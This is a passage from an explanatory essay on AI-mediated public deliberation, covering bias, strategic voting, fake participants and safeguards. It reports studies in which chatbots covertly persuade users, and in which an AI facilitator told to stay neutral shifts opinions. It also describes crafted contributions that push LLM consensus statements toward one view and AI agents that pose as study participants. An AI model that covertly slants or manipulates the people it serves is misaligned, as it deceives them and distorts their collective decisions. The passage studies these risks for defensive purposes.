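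An AI seems to have more influence when people believe it is neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, and had GPT-4.1 argue against it. Telling people beforehand that the AI was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. Those who were warned also argued back more. Most of the effect remained, so a warning gives only partial protection. The AI was defending the consensus among economists, however, so the people who resisted it most weren't necessarily better off.

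Asking participants whether they trust a mediator is a poor way to find out if it is slanted. Velez and colleagues found that users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it slightly more biased than other users rated theirs, but trusted it about as much. In the study by Parisi and colleagues, AI facilitators shifted people's donations, yet people trusted the process more with them.

### Can participants game the result?

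Participants can tilt a result by misreporting what they think. Suppose nine residents rate three plans for a street from 1 to 7, and the plan with the highest average wins:

| | Close in the afternoon | Close all day | No closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three residents | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Four residents | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Two residents | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | 4.67 | 4.56 | 2.89 |

If everyone rates the plans honestly, the afternoon plan wins. But if just one of the four who prefer an all-day closure rates the afternoon plan 1 instead of 4, its average drops to 4.33 and the all-day closure wins.

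In a ranked vote, where only the order counts, that exaggeration does not change the result. The afternoon plan still beats the all-day closure by 5 to 4 and beats no closure by 7 to 2.

The four could still win, though, if they all pretended to like the afternoon plan least. The all-day closure would then beat no closure by 7 to 2, no closure would beat the afternoon plan by 6 to 3, and the afternoon plan would beat the all-day closure by 5 to 4. The Schulze method gives the least weight to the narrowest of these victories, which is the afternoon plan's, so the all-day closure would win.

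The ranked vote still makes cheating harder. It now takes all four residents, and they need a good idea of how the others will vote. Their plan can also backfire. If the first three residents had preferred no closure to an all-day closure, the same trick would have led to no closure, the result the four like least.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when three or more options can win, every ranked voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote, unless it relies on chance or lets one person decide. Most people would struggle to spot these opportunities, but an AI agent that votes on its user's behalf, as on Habermolt, might find them. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets out a way to measure how often LLMs find such opportunities.

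Members of a Habermas Machine group can influence its simulated election only through what they write. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested ordinary LLMs that write consensus statements, using opinions from a 2023 UK experiment. It mixed in contributions designed to amplify one view, erase another or change the subject. A filter for suspicious text, a more structured format for opinions and extra training together made these contributions much less likely to push the LLMs' statements the wrong way. But better filters may lead to more sophisticated attacks.

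Exaggeration doesn't always change the outcome. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) is a mathematical model of people who know a platform is combining their opinions. In the model, the distortion depends on whether the people who can most easily misreport also tend to share an opinion. The effects can cancel out if both sides exaggerate equally, but if mainly one side does, the consensus moves toward that side's opinion.

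### Fake and coordinated participants

One person can gain more influence by pretending to be many. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes AI agents that can complete an online study by themselves, from consent form to written answers, and take whatever stance their user chooses.

Organizers may not be able to spot these contributions by reading them. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* showed people in the UK answers from the BBC debate programme Question Time alongside AI imitations of the same speakers. Participants rated the imitations higher on all three qualities.

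The damage from fake accounts depends partly on how a platform counts votes. Bridging gives some protection against a flood of identical accounts, because together they make up only one opinion group. But that group could still lower the scores of comments that everyone else likes by rejecting them. Rules that guarantee representation could let fake accounts claim a statement of their own. If ten statements are chosen, any like-minded tenth of the participants can claim one, so 112 fake accounts added to 1,000 real people would be enough.

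Coordination between real people is harder to judge. A tenants' union can legitimately ask its members to submit the same comment. The consultation's organizer could list the argument once and separately report how many people submitted it.

Random invitations, like those for the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, make fake participation much harder because outsiders can't sign themselves up. An open consultation could check identities instead. It could also link each person's accounts across channels, as suggested by the model of strategic misreporting. But where people can be arrested for speaking openly, a list of who said what could be more dangerous than a few fake accounts.

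### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Outsiders have already found a slant in an AI tool with the help of its published instructions. The social network X uses an LLM called Grok to explain posts, and it publishes the prompt. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran this prompt on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. Most of Grok's claims about the anti-abortion posts supported the post's position, compared with 35% of its claims about the posts in favor of abortion rights. They then removed X's four guidelines from the prompt one at a time. When they removed the one that asked for "challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant.

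This kind of audit works only if the published prompt is the one in use, and it can't trace a slant that comes from training. Companies may also have little legal reason to look for such a slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law is unlikely to prevent these biases, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act requires developers to test for them.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes an AI facilitator that follows a readable rulebook and cites the rules behind each decision. In two studies with 894 people in total, participants' opinions moved 0.15 points on a five-point scale toward the proposals they were discussing, although the facilitator had instructions to stay neutral. The discussion itself may have caused this shift, but if the facilitator caused it, an auditor could search the rulebook for the reason.

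Comparing several models can reveal a bias that only one of them has. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases in models from different developers, and all five models that Cunningham and colleagues tested favoured the same political side, so agreement between models is weak evidence of neutrality. It might be more useful to reverse every opinion in a group and see whether the AI's statement reverses too. If the statement for a group of four supporters and one opponent firmly endorses the closure, the statement for four opponents and one supporter should reject it just as firmly. No one seems to have published a test of this kind for an AI mediator.

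The best-tested safeguard is to let participants check how the AI has represented them. The Habermas Machine's critique round gave minority views more weight, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used people's ratings to help show that summaries represented minority views less well. But while people can judge whether a statement reflects their own opinion, they can't easily tell whether it treats everyone else fairly. The autocomplete experiments also suggest that many would miss a slant even in their own writing.

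Checking also takes effort, and people could abuse it. Zaghouani suggests allowing each person about three challenges per round, and more for people in small opinion groups. Participants would also have to approve the final text and could veto it. Neither idea has been tested.

No published study seems to have tested whether people asked to approve a slanted statement notice the slant. They may approve too readily. Players in the chip game usually sent the AI advisor's recommendations unchanged, and few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written. A reviewer who sees only the final statement can't tell what the AI left out, so the organizer should also provide the original opinions and the rejected drafts. If the council runs the tool and wants the street closed, someone outside the council should review the statement.
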